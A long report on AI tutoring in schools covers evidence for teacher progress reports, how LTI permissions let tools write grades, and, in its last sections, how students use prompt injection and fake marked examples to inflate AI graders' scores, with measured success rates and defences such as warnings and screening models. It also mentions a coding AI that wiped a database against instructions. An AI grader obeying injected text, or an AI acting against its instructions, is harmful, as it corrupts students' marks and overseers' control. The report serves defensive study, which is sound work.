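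Meyer wrote four months before the Tennessee results, which support part of his argument, because opening the chat automatically made no detectable difference. The NUMI experiment is evidence against the stronger conclusion that students don't want help from a chatbot, since many of them used help that arrived just after a mistake, in a lesson where they had a reason to understand it.

The redesigned Khanmigo adds three things at once: help at such moments, questions about students' reasoning, and information about their mastery. If students start using it more, Khan Academy will have to test these changes separately to find out whether the information about mastery contributed to the increase.

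## Progress reports to teachers

Most of the Tennessee students ignored Khanmigo's chat box, but the platform still recorded their answers, and a teacher can use such a record even if the AI has no access to it. If Tom's teacher learns on Tuesday morning that he wrote 423 for 47 × 36 on Monday night, she can go over the second row with him herself. The best evidence on whether this kind of reporting raises scores comes from ASSISTments, a free maths homework platform much older than ChatGPT.

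### What teachers see in ASSISTments

Neil Heffernan, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, built ASSISTments in 2003 and runs it with his wife, Cristina. According to The Hechinger Report, roughly 3,000 teachers and 130,000 students used it in the 2022–23 school year. The teacher assigns homework, often from the class's textbook. Students work on paper, type in their answers and immediately see whether they are right. They can try again, and many problems come with hints.

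The software adapts very little to each student. The teacher decides who does which problems, and the whole class can get the same ones. The main exception is the "skill builder", a set of similar problems that a student works on until he reaches a target, such as three correct answers in a row.

The report is a grid with a row for each student and a column for each problem. It gives the percentage of the class who got each problem right and any common wrong answers. If nine students typed 423 for a problem, the teacher sees 423 at the top of that column and can probably guess why they made the mistake. She can also hide the names and project the grid for the class to discuss. Ordinary code can produce all of this by counting answers.

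### The Maine trial and its successors

Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, tested ASSISTments in Maine, which gives every seventh-grader a laptop to take home. They paired most of the schools by size and earlier test scores, then randomly chose one school in each pair to get the platform. The other schools kept their usual homework and got ASSISTments two years later. Teachers in the chosen schools practised with it for a year before the researchers measured its effect on the next year's students. These teachers had five days of summer training over the two years, and a coach visited nearly all of them at least three times.

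The final analysis covered 2,850 students in 43 schools. At the end of seventh grade, students in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 SD higher on TerraNova, a national standardised test that the publisher marked without knowing which schools had the platform. The published statistics imply a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.31 SD. A gain of 0.18 SD would move a median student to about the 57th percentile. This was a good result for a platform that students used for an average of 14 hours over the year, mostly in place of other homework.

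The gain is harder to convert into time at school. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for ASSISTments* (2024) puts it at 60% of a seventh-grader's normal yearly progress, based on six national tests. On TerraNova's scale, the gain was 8.84 points, while the national average rises by 8 points between the start of seventh grade and the start of eighth. By that standard the platform added more than a full year of progress, which seems far too much for 14 hours of homework, so the figure in SDs is safer to use.

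Later studies found smaller effects:

| Study | Schools and students | Support for teachers | Effect on maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, randomised | 43 schools, 2,850 students | Summer training and visits from an expert coach | 0.18 SD at the end of the year |
| North Carolina, randomised | 63 schools, 5,991 students | Summer training and visits from local coaches | 0.10 SD one year later |
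| 24 states, matched comparison | 36 schools, 2,855 students | Eight online sessions | 0.04 SD at the end of the year, not significant |

The pandemic interrupted the North Carolina trial when schools closed in March 2020. Overdeck's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement*, a summary by a charitable foundation, reports that 43% of the teachers with ASSISTments carried on remotely. The state cancelled the test that the researchers had planned to use, so they used its eighth-grade test from spring 2021, a year after the programme had ended. *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports the 0.10 SD gain (p = 0.011). In the ASSISTments group, 21.5% of students met the state's proficiency standard, compared with 15.8% of the others.

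A gain that survives a year of disrupted schooling is impressive, because the effects of most programmes fade. Two of the five researchers on that paper are the Heffernans, but the trial was registered in advance, and a US government review, What Works Clearinghouse's *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025), gave the trial's methods the top rating. About a third of the original students in each group are missing from the results. According to Blueprints' *ASSISTments*, an entry in a register of tested programmes, many of them were advanced students who took a different maths test.

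The national study is the most relevant to reports because its online sessions trained teachers to use them, but it has the weakest design. *Applying a Partially Nested Regression Model to Evaluate the Impact of ASSISTments* (Huang, Feng and Li, 2025) compared each student with the average of up to 51 similar students elsewhere in the country, rather than using random assignment. Students who started below the 50th percentile did 0.10 SD better than their matches (p = 0.020). These students gained 1.20 points on the test while the average gain was only 0.67, so the stronger students must have gained almost nothing.

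Results also varied a lot from one teacher to another. Huang and colleagues' model implies a standard deviation between teachers of about 3.4 points, five times the average gain. Some teachers may have made much better use of the reports than others, but the comparison students weren't grouped by teacher, so the model can't separate skill with ASSISTments from skill at teaching maths.

The Maine and North Carolina trials don't settle whether reports mainly help weaker students. In Maine, students at or below the median gained 0.29 SD and the rest gained 0.12 SD, a significant difference. Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the North Carolina trial, describes suggestive evidence of the opposite pattern there. I doubt a school could predict which of its students will gain most.

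### Feedback to the student or information for the teacher

None of these studies can show how much the reports contributed, because schools with ASSISTments got instant feedback, hints, skill builders, reports and teacher training together. Tom might have learned more because the software marked 423 wrong on Monday night, even if his teacher never opened the grid.

Some small experiments support that explanation. Roschelle and colleagues describe one in which 63 students typed in their homework answers. The computer immediately told half of them whether they were right, and their teacher told the other half the next day. The students with immediate feedback did better on a later test. VanLehn's comparison of tutoring programs also suggested that feedback on the current problem accounts for much of the programs' benefit.

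The Maine researchers used a mediation test to look for the teachers' contribution to the gains. The test multiplies the platform's estimated effect on how teachers reviewed homework by the estimated strength of the association between that kind of review and higher scores. Blueprints reports no significant effect through this change in homework review. *ASSISTments Efficacy & Replication Studies*, a page by SRI, the institute that led the trial, says that teachers used the platform to target their teaching, but that the role of this in the gains "was unclear".

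The test could easily have missed a real contribution from the reports. Suppose the platform increased targeted review by half an SD, and each SD of targeted review raised scores by 0.06 SD. The reports would then add 0.03 SD, while the standard error of the whole effect in Maine was about 0.06. Teachers opened 75% of the reports available to them. IES's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of ASSISTments for Improving Math Achievement* describes a planned trial in 80 schools that included video of how teachers reviewed homework, which would show more directly what they did with the information.

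A cleaner experiment would give every student the same feedback and let only half the teachers see the reports. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven came close to this in *Student Learning Benefits of a Mixed-Reality Teacher Awareness Tool in AI-Enhanced Classrooms* (2018), with 286 middle-school students in 18 classes. All the students used the same kind of tutoring software. In some classes, the teacher wore glasses that displayed symbols above students' heads based on an analysis of their work, for instance when a student was stuck or misusing hints. Other teachers had a reduced version without this analysis, or no glasses.

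Students learned more when their teacher had the full version than in either of the other conditions, and the gap between stronger and weaker students narrowed. This is the best evidence that giving teachers information about students can help. However, the study had only eight teachers, and live alerts are quite different from a weekly report, because a teacher who sees a symbol over Tom's head can go to him while he is still stuck.

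### Reports that made no difference

Many other reporting systems have had little effect. In *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (2024), Kaliisa and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of learning dashboards (screens that summarise data about students' work). They found no good evidence that dashboards had improved achievement as promised. Most effects were negligible or small, and many studies compared people who used a dashboard with people who didn't, who may well have been less motivated to begin with. Dashboards for students differ from reports for teachers, so the review is only a rough guide here.

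Roschelle and colleagues cite several more relevant trials, in which schools tested students a few times a year and gave teachers the results, with mixed effects or none. They argue that those results came too rarely and covered too many topics, whereas ASSISTments reports on each problem every day. Their account of what a teacher needs seems plausible to me. She can't use a 43% score on "number and operations" in November to decide what to teach on Tuesday morning, but she can use the fact that nine students wrote 423. However, they proposed this explanation after the results were known, and the ASSISTments trials did not vary how often teachers got their reports.

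### Two ways to report without write access

A school can get progress reports on AI tutoring without letting the AI write to any record. Ordinary software can do the reporting, as it does in ASSISTments, where the platform's code marks each student's answers and saves each result with the time and the number of hints. The language model has no connection to the database, so it can tutor without any memory of the student, and a mistake in its reply can't directly alter the log.

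The other way is for the AI to draft a summary that a teacher chooses to save. At the end of a session, the software sends the model the conversation with a prompt to summarize it in a few sentences. The model returns text, as it does when it answers Tom, so it needs only same-session access. The software shows the draft to his teacher, who can correct it, save it under her own account or discard it. If the software later shows the saved note to the AI, the school has added a read-only record that a person has checked.

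Each method loses something:

| What happened | Log of answers | AI draft saved by the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Tom first answered 423 | Recorded | Only if the AI mentions it |
| He reached 1,692 after six hints in the chat | Recorded as correct; the help is lost unless the code counts chat hints | Probably, if the AI admits how much it helped |
| He explained that the 3 in 36 stands for 30 | Lost | Only if the AI mentions it |
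| He said his sister had done last week's problems | Lost | Only if the AI mentions it |
| He has been stuck on this skill for five weeks | Visible from the dates | Lost, unless the teacher compares old notes |
| Nine students made the same mistake | Visible from a simple count | Hard to spot, since each draft covers one student |

The log doesn't record what a student shows only in conversation. This matters more with a chatbot than it did with ASSISTments, where nearly all of a student's work consisted of answers entered in boxes. A student who comes to understand a problem by discussing it and one who gets the tutor to reveal the answer can have identical log entries. Developers can fix part of this with little work. The code can mark an answer as assisted whenever the student used the chat on that problem, without anyone reading the chat, though it still couldn't distinguish a good explanation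 from a lucky guess.

Drafts keep some of that evidence, but they depend on the model's judgement and the teacher's time. In the LongTutor tests, no model scored above about 54% on diagnosing students from their records, so a statement in a draft such as "Tom does not understand place value" should be treated with some suspicion. It would be safer to ask the model for Tom's own words and the number of hints he needed, and leave the diagnosis to his teacher. She also can't check a summary for omissions unless she reads the conversation. In the UK trial, tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged, but they could see the whole chat.

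Time is probably the bigger obstacle. Tennessee students had 1.7 chats a week with Khanmigo, so a teacher with 100 such students would get about 170 drafts a week. Reading them would take her 85 minutes at 30 seconds each, and reading the full transcripts would take more than eight hours at three minutes each. Teachers in Maine opened 75% of their reports, but each report was one grid for a whole class, so we can't infer how many individual drafts teachers would read. If a teacher saves every draft without reading it, the AI has write access in practice.

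The two methods work better together. The software can use the log to find the few students who are stuck or whose correct answers all came with help, then request drafts about only them. With ten drafts a week instead of 170, Tom's teacher might have time to open the conversation and see what he said about the 3.

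## Writing grades to the gradebook

Tom's teacher may want a score for his homework in the LMS gradebook. She can type in 8 out of 10 herself, or the tutoring software can send it. Software usually sends scores under a standard that tightly limits what it can see or change. The score can still be wrong, though, and most of the risk depends on whether it came from an answer key, a teacher or a language model.

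### How a score gets into the LMS

Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI) is a standard for connecting outside software to an LMS, and LTI Advantage is its current set of services. The service for grades is 1EdTech's *Assignment and Grade Services* (1EdTech is the organisation that publishes the standard). Canvas supports it, and D2L's *Assignment and Grades Services extension with LTI 1.3* describes the same service in Brightspace, another LMS. For Tom's homework, it would work like this:

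1. **Launch.** Tom's teacher creates an assignment and selects the tutor as an outside tool. When Tom opens the assignment, as Instructure, the company that makes Canvas, explains, the tool loads inside the Canvas page. Canvas also tells the tool which grade services it may use and where to find them.
2. **Access token.** The tool asks Canvas for a token, a string of characters that works like a pass. It signs the request with a private key, and Canvas checks the signature against the tool's public key.
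3. **Grade column.** Canvas usually creates a column in the gradebook when the teacher sets up the assignment. With the right permission, the tool can create one itself.
4. **Score.** The tool sends Tom's ID, his score, the maximum score, the time and a status such as "FullyGraded". If it sends 4 out of 5 and the column is out of 10, the LMS will normally show 8.
5. **Result.** The tool can ask for the grade now in the column, which may differ from the score it sent because the teacher has changed it or deducted marks for lateness.

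The school can grant these permissions separately:

| Permission | What the tool can do |
|---|---|
| Manage columns | Create, change and delete its own grade columns |
| View columns | See its own columns without changing them |
| Post scores | Send scores to its own columns |
| Read results | See the current grades in its own columns |

A tutor that only reports homework scores needs just the third permission, as in an example from 1EdTech. Permission to manage columns requires more trust because a tool that can create a column can also delete it. Even with all four permissions, the tutor can't see or change Tom's grades for anything else.

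### Corrections, drafts and the source of the score

1EdTech gives the LMS final control over a grade. If Tom's teacher sees that he needed six hints and changes his 8 to a 5, the tutor can't edit the 5 directly, but it can send another score. Instructure's *Score* explains that in Canvas a new score overwrites an existing grade by default. A tool can turn on a setting that prevents this, but if the developer forgets to use it, Tom could do one more problem on Thursday and get his 8 back without his teacher noticing.

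The standard also supports teacher approval. The tool reports that a grade needs manual review, and the LMS marks the cell in the gradebook. The teacher clicks the cell, sees Tom's work in the tool and decides on a score, which the tool then sends as final. This would suit an AI that drafts grades, but if the tool includes a provisional score with its request for review, Canvas updates the grade straight away. To keep the AI's draft out of the gradebook, the developer should send the request without a score.

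The school can't see from any of this how the tool arrived at the 8. The message has an optional field for the person who marked the work, but a tool can leave it out when a machine did the marking. The tool's ordinary code normally holds the token and sends the score. If that code calculates the score by counting right answers, the language model can't change the grade. If it copies a number from the model's reply instead, the model is in effect writing the grade, with the same token and permissions.

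### Account tokens and AI agents

An LTI token belongs to a tool, but Canvas also issues tokens that let an application act for a user. Instructure's *OAuth2* calls these "password equivalent". Each lasts an hour, but the application can renew it without asking the user again. According to Instructure's *Developer Keys*, an application whose key has no limits can reach everything in Canvas that the user can. If Tom's teacher has five classes, the application can probably reach every grade in all five.

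An administrator can limit the key to certain kinds of request, such as reading rubrics (the marking criteria for an assignment). This is much safer, but the limits don't restrict the key to one course, so an application with permission to change grades in one of the teacher's classes could change them in the others too.

An AI agent that controls a web browser doesn't need a token because it can click the same buttons as the logged-in user. AI Productivity's *Canvas Launches IgniteAI Agent for Faculty, Deliberately Blocks AI Grading* reports a public demonstration that an outside AI tool could complete whole Canvas courses on its own. An agent in a teacher's account could presumably open her gradebook too, and its changes would be hard for Canvas to distinguish from hers.

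Connectors, which link a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT to other software, raise the same issue. A connector with a teacher's unrestricted Canvas token would let the chatbot change any grade she can change, while one with a read-only token would not let it change any. A school should therefore check what the token allows, because the risk depends little on which chatbot it uses. Telling the chatbot not to change grades is a weak substitute for restricting the token, because the chatbot may not comply, just as the coding system wiped a database against instructions.

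### Who commits the grade in current products

In the main school products, fixed software or a teacher usually enters the grade in the gradebook. Khan Academy's *What's New for the 2025-26 School Year* announces a link to Canvas, Google Classroom and Schoology for districts that use Clever, which connects school software. Clever says its system automatically syncs assignments and grades with their gradebooks. The scores presumably come from Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, so Khanmigo, its AI tutor, doesn't decide them.

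Khanmigo's Canvas integration was for teachers, who could use it to write lesson plans and rubrics. BYU's *Khanmigo Teacher Tools (Canvas LTI for Teachers)* told them to copy and paste Khanmigo's output into Canvas. The integration is no longer available, according to an August 2026 update to University of St. Thomas' *Khanmigo*.

Google Classroom can receive scores in several ways. Clever's software sends them automatically, while ASSISTments sends them only when the teacher presses an upload button. ASSISTments warns her that the upload will replace any existing scores, including any she changed in the gradebook. Google Workspace Marketplace's *Transfer Khan Academy™ Assignments to Google Classroom™* describes an add-on from another company that sends Khan Academy results, with a choice between credit for completion, the score by the due date and the best score ever.

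Jenis explains in *LTI 1.3 For Teachers* that CodeHS, a programming-education site, sends grades to Canvas as soon as students submit their work. If the teacher marks an assignment herself, the site sends nothing until she has finalised the grade.

Canvas's grading assistance comes closest to having an AI do the marking. Instructure released it on 18 April 2026, switched off by default. According to Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader*, the teacher presses a button and the AI fills in a rating and a comment for each part of the rubric. The teacher can edit these and must press "Submit Assessment" to record them. Students see a label saying the evaluation was AI-assisted. Instructure warns that the feature doesn't check facts and isn't well suited to questions with one correct answer, so it would be the wrong tool for marking a problem like 47 × 36.

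Some universities have been cautious about the feature. Boise State University's *Canvas AI Features (Ignite AI)* lists it as disabled for all courses in June 2026, and CU Boulder's *Canvas IgniteAI Feature Preview* says the university left it out of a three-month trial of other Canvas AI features.

Canvas also has a general AI agent for teachers. Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent can't do* stated in April 2026 that the agent, by design, won't modify grades. Instructure's *IgniteAI features coming to Canada* adds that it applies no action without the user's approval. The agent has since gained a useful way to act on grades without changing them. ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026), a conference report by an author whose travel Instructure paid for, describes it finding every student who scored under 70% on a quiz and sending them review materials.

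The partnership between Instructure and OpenAI is harder to classify because the evidence sent to the gradebook might not be a grade. Teachers would set up an AI conversation as an assignment, and Instructure promised in July 2025 that "key learning evidence" would return to the gradebook. GovTech reports that teachers specify what evidence the AI should generate. It could be a summary that a teacher reads before setting the score herself. In December 2025, Instructure still described the feature as experimental.

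| Product | What can reach the gradebook | Who or what commits the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy through Clever | Assignment scores | Fixed software |
| Khan Academy add-on for Google Classroom | Completion or scores | Fixed software, under a rule the teacher picks |
| ASSISTments | Homework scores | Teacher, by pressing upload |
| CodeHS | Automatic scores or teachers' marks | Fixed software, or the teacher for work she marks |
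| Canvas grading assistance | AI-drafted ratings and comments | Teacher |
| Canvas agent | No grade changes, as of April 2026 | Teacher, without the agent |
| OpenAI and Instructure assignment | "Learning evidence" | Unclear, and still experimental in December 2025 |
| Claude or ChatGPT with a connector | Depends on the connector's permissions | Possibly the AI |

### Four arrangements compared

A school that wants to limit the AI's role has four main options. It can send nothing to the gradebook, send only whether a student finished, let the AI draft a grade for a teacher to approve, or let the AI write the grade directly. The times below are for one assignment from 100 students, assuming ten seconds to type in a score, five minutes to mark a short essay and two minutes to check an AI's draft.

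| Arrangement | Teacher's time | How errors come to light | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 17 minutes of typing, plus 8 hours 20 minutes if she marks essays | She sees each score as she enters it | A typing slip changes one mark |
| Completion only | Almost none | The student can show that he did the work | Credit for careless work, or a missing tick |
| AI draft, teacher approves | 3 hours 20 minutes | She notices, if she reads the work | Limited to the marks she approves |
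| Direct AI write | Almost none at first | A student complains or someone checks a sample | The same fault could affect every class using the tool |

Code can mark Tom's multiplication, so automatic transfer saves only the 17 minutes of typing. An AI draft could save much more on essays, about five hours in this example. Instructure's *How IgniteAI does more than just save instructors time* says its grading assistance can "shave hours off your work week", but this is a sales claim, and the saving depends on how carefully the teacher checks. A teacher who reads every essay as closely as she would without the AI may save little more than the time it takes to write comments, while one who hardly reads them saves nearly all the marking time but catches few errors.

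When an AI tutor writes grades directly to the gradebook, a mistake can also spread before anyone sees it. Instructure's *Instructor FAQ* describes an automatic link that carries grades from Canvas to PowerSchool, where a school may keep another gradebook, so a wrong grade could appear in both systems the same day. The link can also carry the correction once someone finds the mistake.

Schools seem unlikely to rush to let AI tutors write grades directly to the gradebook. ListEdTech reports that in Instructure's survey of 1,125 people, 88% to 94% were sceptical about using AI for high-stakes grading or academic decisions. Twenty weekly homework scores can decide a final grade, even though a single score is not high-stakes.

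### The Massachusetts essay-scoring fault

A Massachusetts case shows that people can catch a machine's scoring errors before they become final. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, reports that a technical fault in 2025 gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in the state's MCAS tests. The state education department, DESE, said the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That doesn't match the total, since 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

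The state sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores looked wrong. A colleague re-marked three essays. Two were off by one or two points, and the third rose from 0 to 6 out of 7. The testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others, and the problem was over by early August.

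The state already had people checking the computer's scores. DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* explains that in grades 3 to 8, a computer gives each essay its first score and trained markers re-read 10%. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from a computer and one from a person. If all the faulty essays were in the lower grades and the 10% were a random sample, the markers would have seen about 140 of them, or about one in every 540 essays they re-read. Errors that rare would be easy to miss among ordinary disagreements over marks. The Lowell teacher had an advantage over the markers because she knew her students' work.

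The fault affected about 0.19% of essays. At that rate, a teacher who set 100 students 20 assignments a year would record about four wrong marks. The rate counts only one known fault in a system built for a state test, so it doesn't estimate how often AI graders are wrong. The delay before results became final is a more useful lesson. A school could copy it by keeping AI-assisted marks provisional for a week and letting students question them.

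### Whether tutor work should count

The best educational argument for sending tutor work to the gradebook is that students might take the work more seriously. Most students in the Tennessee trial seldom talked to Khanmigo, and a few marks for doing so might have changed that. But none of the trials described so far compared tutor work that counted towards a grade with the same work that didn't. In Taipei, students had to finish their homework to earn a certificate, but the rule applied to both groups.

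The nearest evidence comes from the NUMI experiment. The AI tutor seemed to help more when students had to get three answers in a row right, but without the AI, that rule didn't raise scores a week later. A requirement can thus produce the behaviour it rewards without much lasting learning. The program enforced the rule itself, without connecting to a gradebook.

Grading the tutoring conversation could do harm. If Tom loses marks for his first answer of 423, he has a reason to get the answer from his sister before he starts, which would hide the mistake the tutor could have helped him fix. He might also learn to coax a better score out of the AI. Credit for completion removes the penalty for being wrong, but he could earn it by typing "idk" until the session ends. It would be safer to leave the tutoring ungraded and count a short quiz that students take without the tutor, so that Tom has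 a reason to learn from his mistakes but isn't penalized for making them while he practices.

Every teaching function described so far still works if the tutor can't write grades, because the platform can keep its records in its own database and Tom's teacher can still read the report.

Permission to read grades also adds little. Through LTI, the tutor can see that the teacher changed the 8 it submitted to a 5, but not that Tom got every multiplication question wrong on Friday's paper test. It would need much broader access to the gradebook to learn that, unless his teacher told it.

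## How students manipulate AI graders

A student can also trick an AI grader into giving a wrong score. To mark an essay, the grading software combines the marking instructions, the rubric, perhaps a model answer, and the essay into one text for the language model to read. The model has no separate channel for the school's instructions, so it may act on a sentence in the essay that is addressed to the grader. This is called prompt injection, which means that an AI follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its operator.

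A teacher who found such a sentence in Tom's homework would know that Tom wrote it. The software can label his work as the student's answer, but the label is also text, so Tom could type a false one.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz given to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex. The printed page had five questions, but the PDF also contained a sixth that software could extract and people couldn't see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway. A student could hide a request for marks in an essay in the same way, and a teacher who checked the printout wouldn't see it.

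### Cases from real courses

In the best-documented classroom case, almost half the students tried to trick the grader. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a course on generative AI at National Taiwan University with 1,028 students. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, marked six of the ten assignments, and the marks counted toward students' grades. Students ran the grader on their own work, up to about 80 times per assignment, and handed in whichever evaluation they preferred. Ordinary code then searched the evaluation for a line with the final score.

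The instructors didn't ban injection, because they thought its workings were an important topic for the course. Asked about it afterwards, 47% of students didn't deny having tried it. The most popular target was an essay assignment, where 44% reported an attempt. Chiang and colleagues ran the grader 20 times on each of five such submissions:

| What the student submitted | Average score out of 10 | Lowest and highest |
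|---|---|---|
| A bare request for full marks | 8.5 | 0 and 10 |
| A new marking rule, with no real essay | 3.6 | 0 and 10 |
| A request that the grader write the essay | 6.3 | 0 and 10 |
| A second, easier task to mark instead | 10 | 10 and 10 |
| A normal essay with an extra marking rule | 94 | 94 and 94 |

The manipulation worked partly because of how the code extracted the score. With the bare request, GPT-4's replies made clear that the submission didn't deserve a high mark, but they sometimes repeated the student's words, and the code took the score from those words. Code can reject an impossible mark such as 94 out of 10, but a false score within the range would pass that check.

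The 47% figure is probably much too high for an ordinary class, because these students had chosen a course on generative AI and nobody had forbidden them to experiment. Within the course, 51% of engineering and computer science students tried injection, compared with 27% of liberal arts students.

By contrast, *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) reports no injection attempts in a bioinformatics course in Ljubljana. Language models marked most of the 119 students' written answers, and those marks counted unless a student asked for a human review. Students never saw the grader's instructions, and the models graded their answers only once, after the deadline. Human assistants also marked a quarter of the answers, and students didn't know which. Any of these differences might have discouraged cheating, as might the course's subject.

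Teachers have used hidden text too. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) reports that Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University, put an instruction in white type in an exam question, telling any AI that read it to include an irrelevant place name. He says the name turned up in the answers of 32 of his 35 students. Daily Dot's *'Madagascar Has Nothing to Do With the Industrial Revolution'* had no independent confirmation of the numbers, and notes the objection that a student might paste the question into a word processor, see the instruction and follow it without using AI.

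### Laboratory results

Two 2026 studies measured how much an injection can raise a score. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 marked 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays from a national trial exam in Estonia. It marked each essay twice, once as written and once with an added sentence that claimed to override the marking instructions.

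The added sentence raised scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and the largest gain was 16. GPT-4.1 normally gave the ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points on average, so the average gain would lift a typical essay to about 24. The model marked the nine parts of the rubric in separate requests, but this didn't prevent the manipulation because each request included the essay with the injected sentence. The grader's prompt had no protection, so the result applies to schools that take no precautions.

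Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, ran a broader test with 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, and 100 real student answers to each. Five models served as graders: GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers assumed a student who had never seen the question, the rubric or the grader's instructions, so each attack had to work on any answer. They tried three kinds:

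- *Handwritten messages* made a false claim about the rubric, the correct answer, the question or the grader's role, or simply demanded full marks.
- *AI-generated messages* came from a second model, which kept rewriting its message to get higher scores from a grader.
- *Fake examples* were 32 invented pieces of marked work, all with full marks, placed before the student's answer. They contained no order to the grader, but they could shift its idea of what deserves a high score.

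On average, 56.9% of the attacks raised the score. Handwritten messages worked every time on Llama, raising its scores by 40% to 83% of the scale, depending on the set of questions. On Gemini they worked 84% to 91% of the time. On Claude, either kind of message succeeded less than 10% of the time, and on some questions the messages lowered the average score. But fake examples raised Claude's scores in 20% to 72% of cases, so a model that resists direct orders may still be vulnerable to a less obvious attack.

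The success rates count any rise in the mark, however small. A model can give the same answer different marks, so some of the smaller rises may have been chance. Chance can't explain the large average gains on Llama and Gemini. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but a school would have to test that on its own grader.

### Gaming a grader without injection

Students can also try to gain marks by writing what they think the grader rewards, such as extra length or words from the rubric. This worked on some older scoring software. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports that one earlier system raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale when an essay contained the same text twice.

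Walsh and Ivan tried similar tricks on a grader that uses language models to score short answers about teamwork and other professional skills. They altered 545 real answers and marked them again, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| The whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| A sentence restating the situation | 3.12 |
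| A stock sentence about acting respectfully | 3.28 |

Only the stock sentence raised the score, and only slightly. It also added some relevant content, so the increase was partly deserved. Answers to the wrong question lost a lot of marks. These results are encouraging, but Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the grader. Naming one skill is also a mild form of keyword stuffing. They didn't test an answer that used every term in the rubric, which a student with the rubric could write.

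A reference answer makes padding less useful. For *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had language models write long answers, vague answers that covered several possibilities, and answers that started correctly and then contradicted themselves. Graders that compared these with a reference answer usually gave them lower average scores than plain answers. On one set of hard science questions, a vague answer turned a wrong mark into a right one at most 9% of the time. When graders could give partial credit, between 13% and 49% of the vague answers scored higher than the plain ones. Models also wrote the plain answers, and each vague answer was a new attempt at the question, so some may have scored higher because they were better.

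Students in Taiwan could get a higher mark by resubmitting the same work unchanged. About 150 of them reported that the same work got different marks on different tries, and one compared the grader to a slot machine. If an essay's marks vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of ten tries will average about 0.8 points above its usual mark. Marking the work once, after the deadline, removes this advantage. Averaging several runs makes the mark steadier but multiplies the cost.

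Students also try to get answers out of AI tutors that give no marks. Each time Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to prevent this, students soon found new ways to do it. Udeshi and colleagues describe a test in which the developers cut back the advice that the maths checker sent to the tutor. The tutor gave away 85.5% fewer answers, but students' cognitive engagement also fell by 18.1%, apparently because more of them kept asking for the answer.

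Khan Academy uses another language model to detect when its tutor gives away answers. That model misses 29% of the cases that human experts identify, and it may most often miss those in which students used their newest methods.

### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to separate the marking instructions more clearly from the student's answer. The software can put tags around the answer and tell the model to treat everything inside them as work to mark, never as an instruction. It can also list common tricks for the model to ignore. Li and colleagues found that such warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%, so there is little reason to leave them out.

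They aren't enough, though. The table shows how often each attack still raised the score, averaged over the five graders, with either warnings in the prompt or a separate screening model called PIGuard:

| Attack | Warnings in the prompt | Screening with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten messages | 46% | 8% |
| AI-generated messages | 22% | 8% |
| Fake examples | 65% | 18% |

Across all attacks, warnings lowered the success rate from 56.9% to about 44%, and screening lowered it to about 11%. On Qwen, warnings made almost no difference to the fake examples, which still worked about 84% of the time. The Taiwanese instructors rewrote their grader's instructions after the first wave of attacks, but students reported at the end of the course that the grader was still ridiculously easy to hack.

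The position of a warning may matter. Li and colleagues measured how much attention Qwen gave to one injected message, meaning the weight the message had in the model's calculations. A warning before the student's answer cut that attention by 54.5%, while warnings after the answer cut it by about 30%. This result is for one model and doesn't show how much the marks changed.

Screening adds a step for every answer and sometimes flags honest work. The published figures imply that PIGuard wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. But half the answers in most of the tests contained an attack, and false flags make up a larger share of all flags when attacks are rarer. If a teacher collects 2,000 answers a year and 1% of them contain an attack, PIGuard would flag about 18 of those 20 answers, along with about 8 honest ones. Nearly a third of the flagged answers would be honest, so the teacher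 should read the work before accusing anybody.

Other screening models did worse than PIGuard. One caught 96% of the handwritten messages but only 3% of the fake examples, and a general-purpose model instructed to act as a guard flagged about 29% of honest essays. PIGuard still missed about a quarter of the attacks on essays. The success rates in the table assume that a flagged answer gets the mark it would have had without the injection, which in practice requires somebody to remove the injected text and mark the answer again.

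A second AI grader can check the first. Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the student's work, the rubric and the original evaluation, and asked whether the student had tried to manipulate the grader. It flagged about 44% of students on the essay assignment, the same share that had admitted trying. The matching totals are reassuring, but GPT-4 could have wrongly flagged some students and missed an equal number who had tried. The first evaluation cost between 5 and 9 US cents, and a check of similar length would roughly double that.

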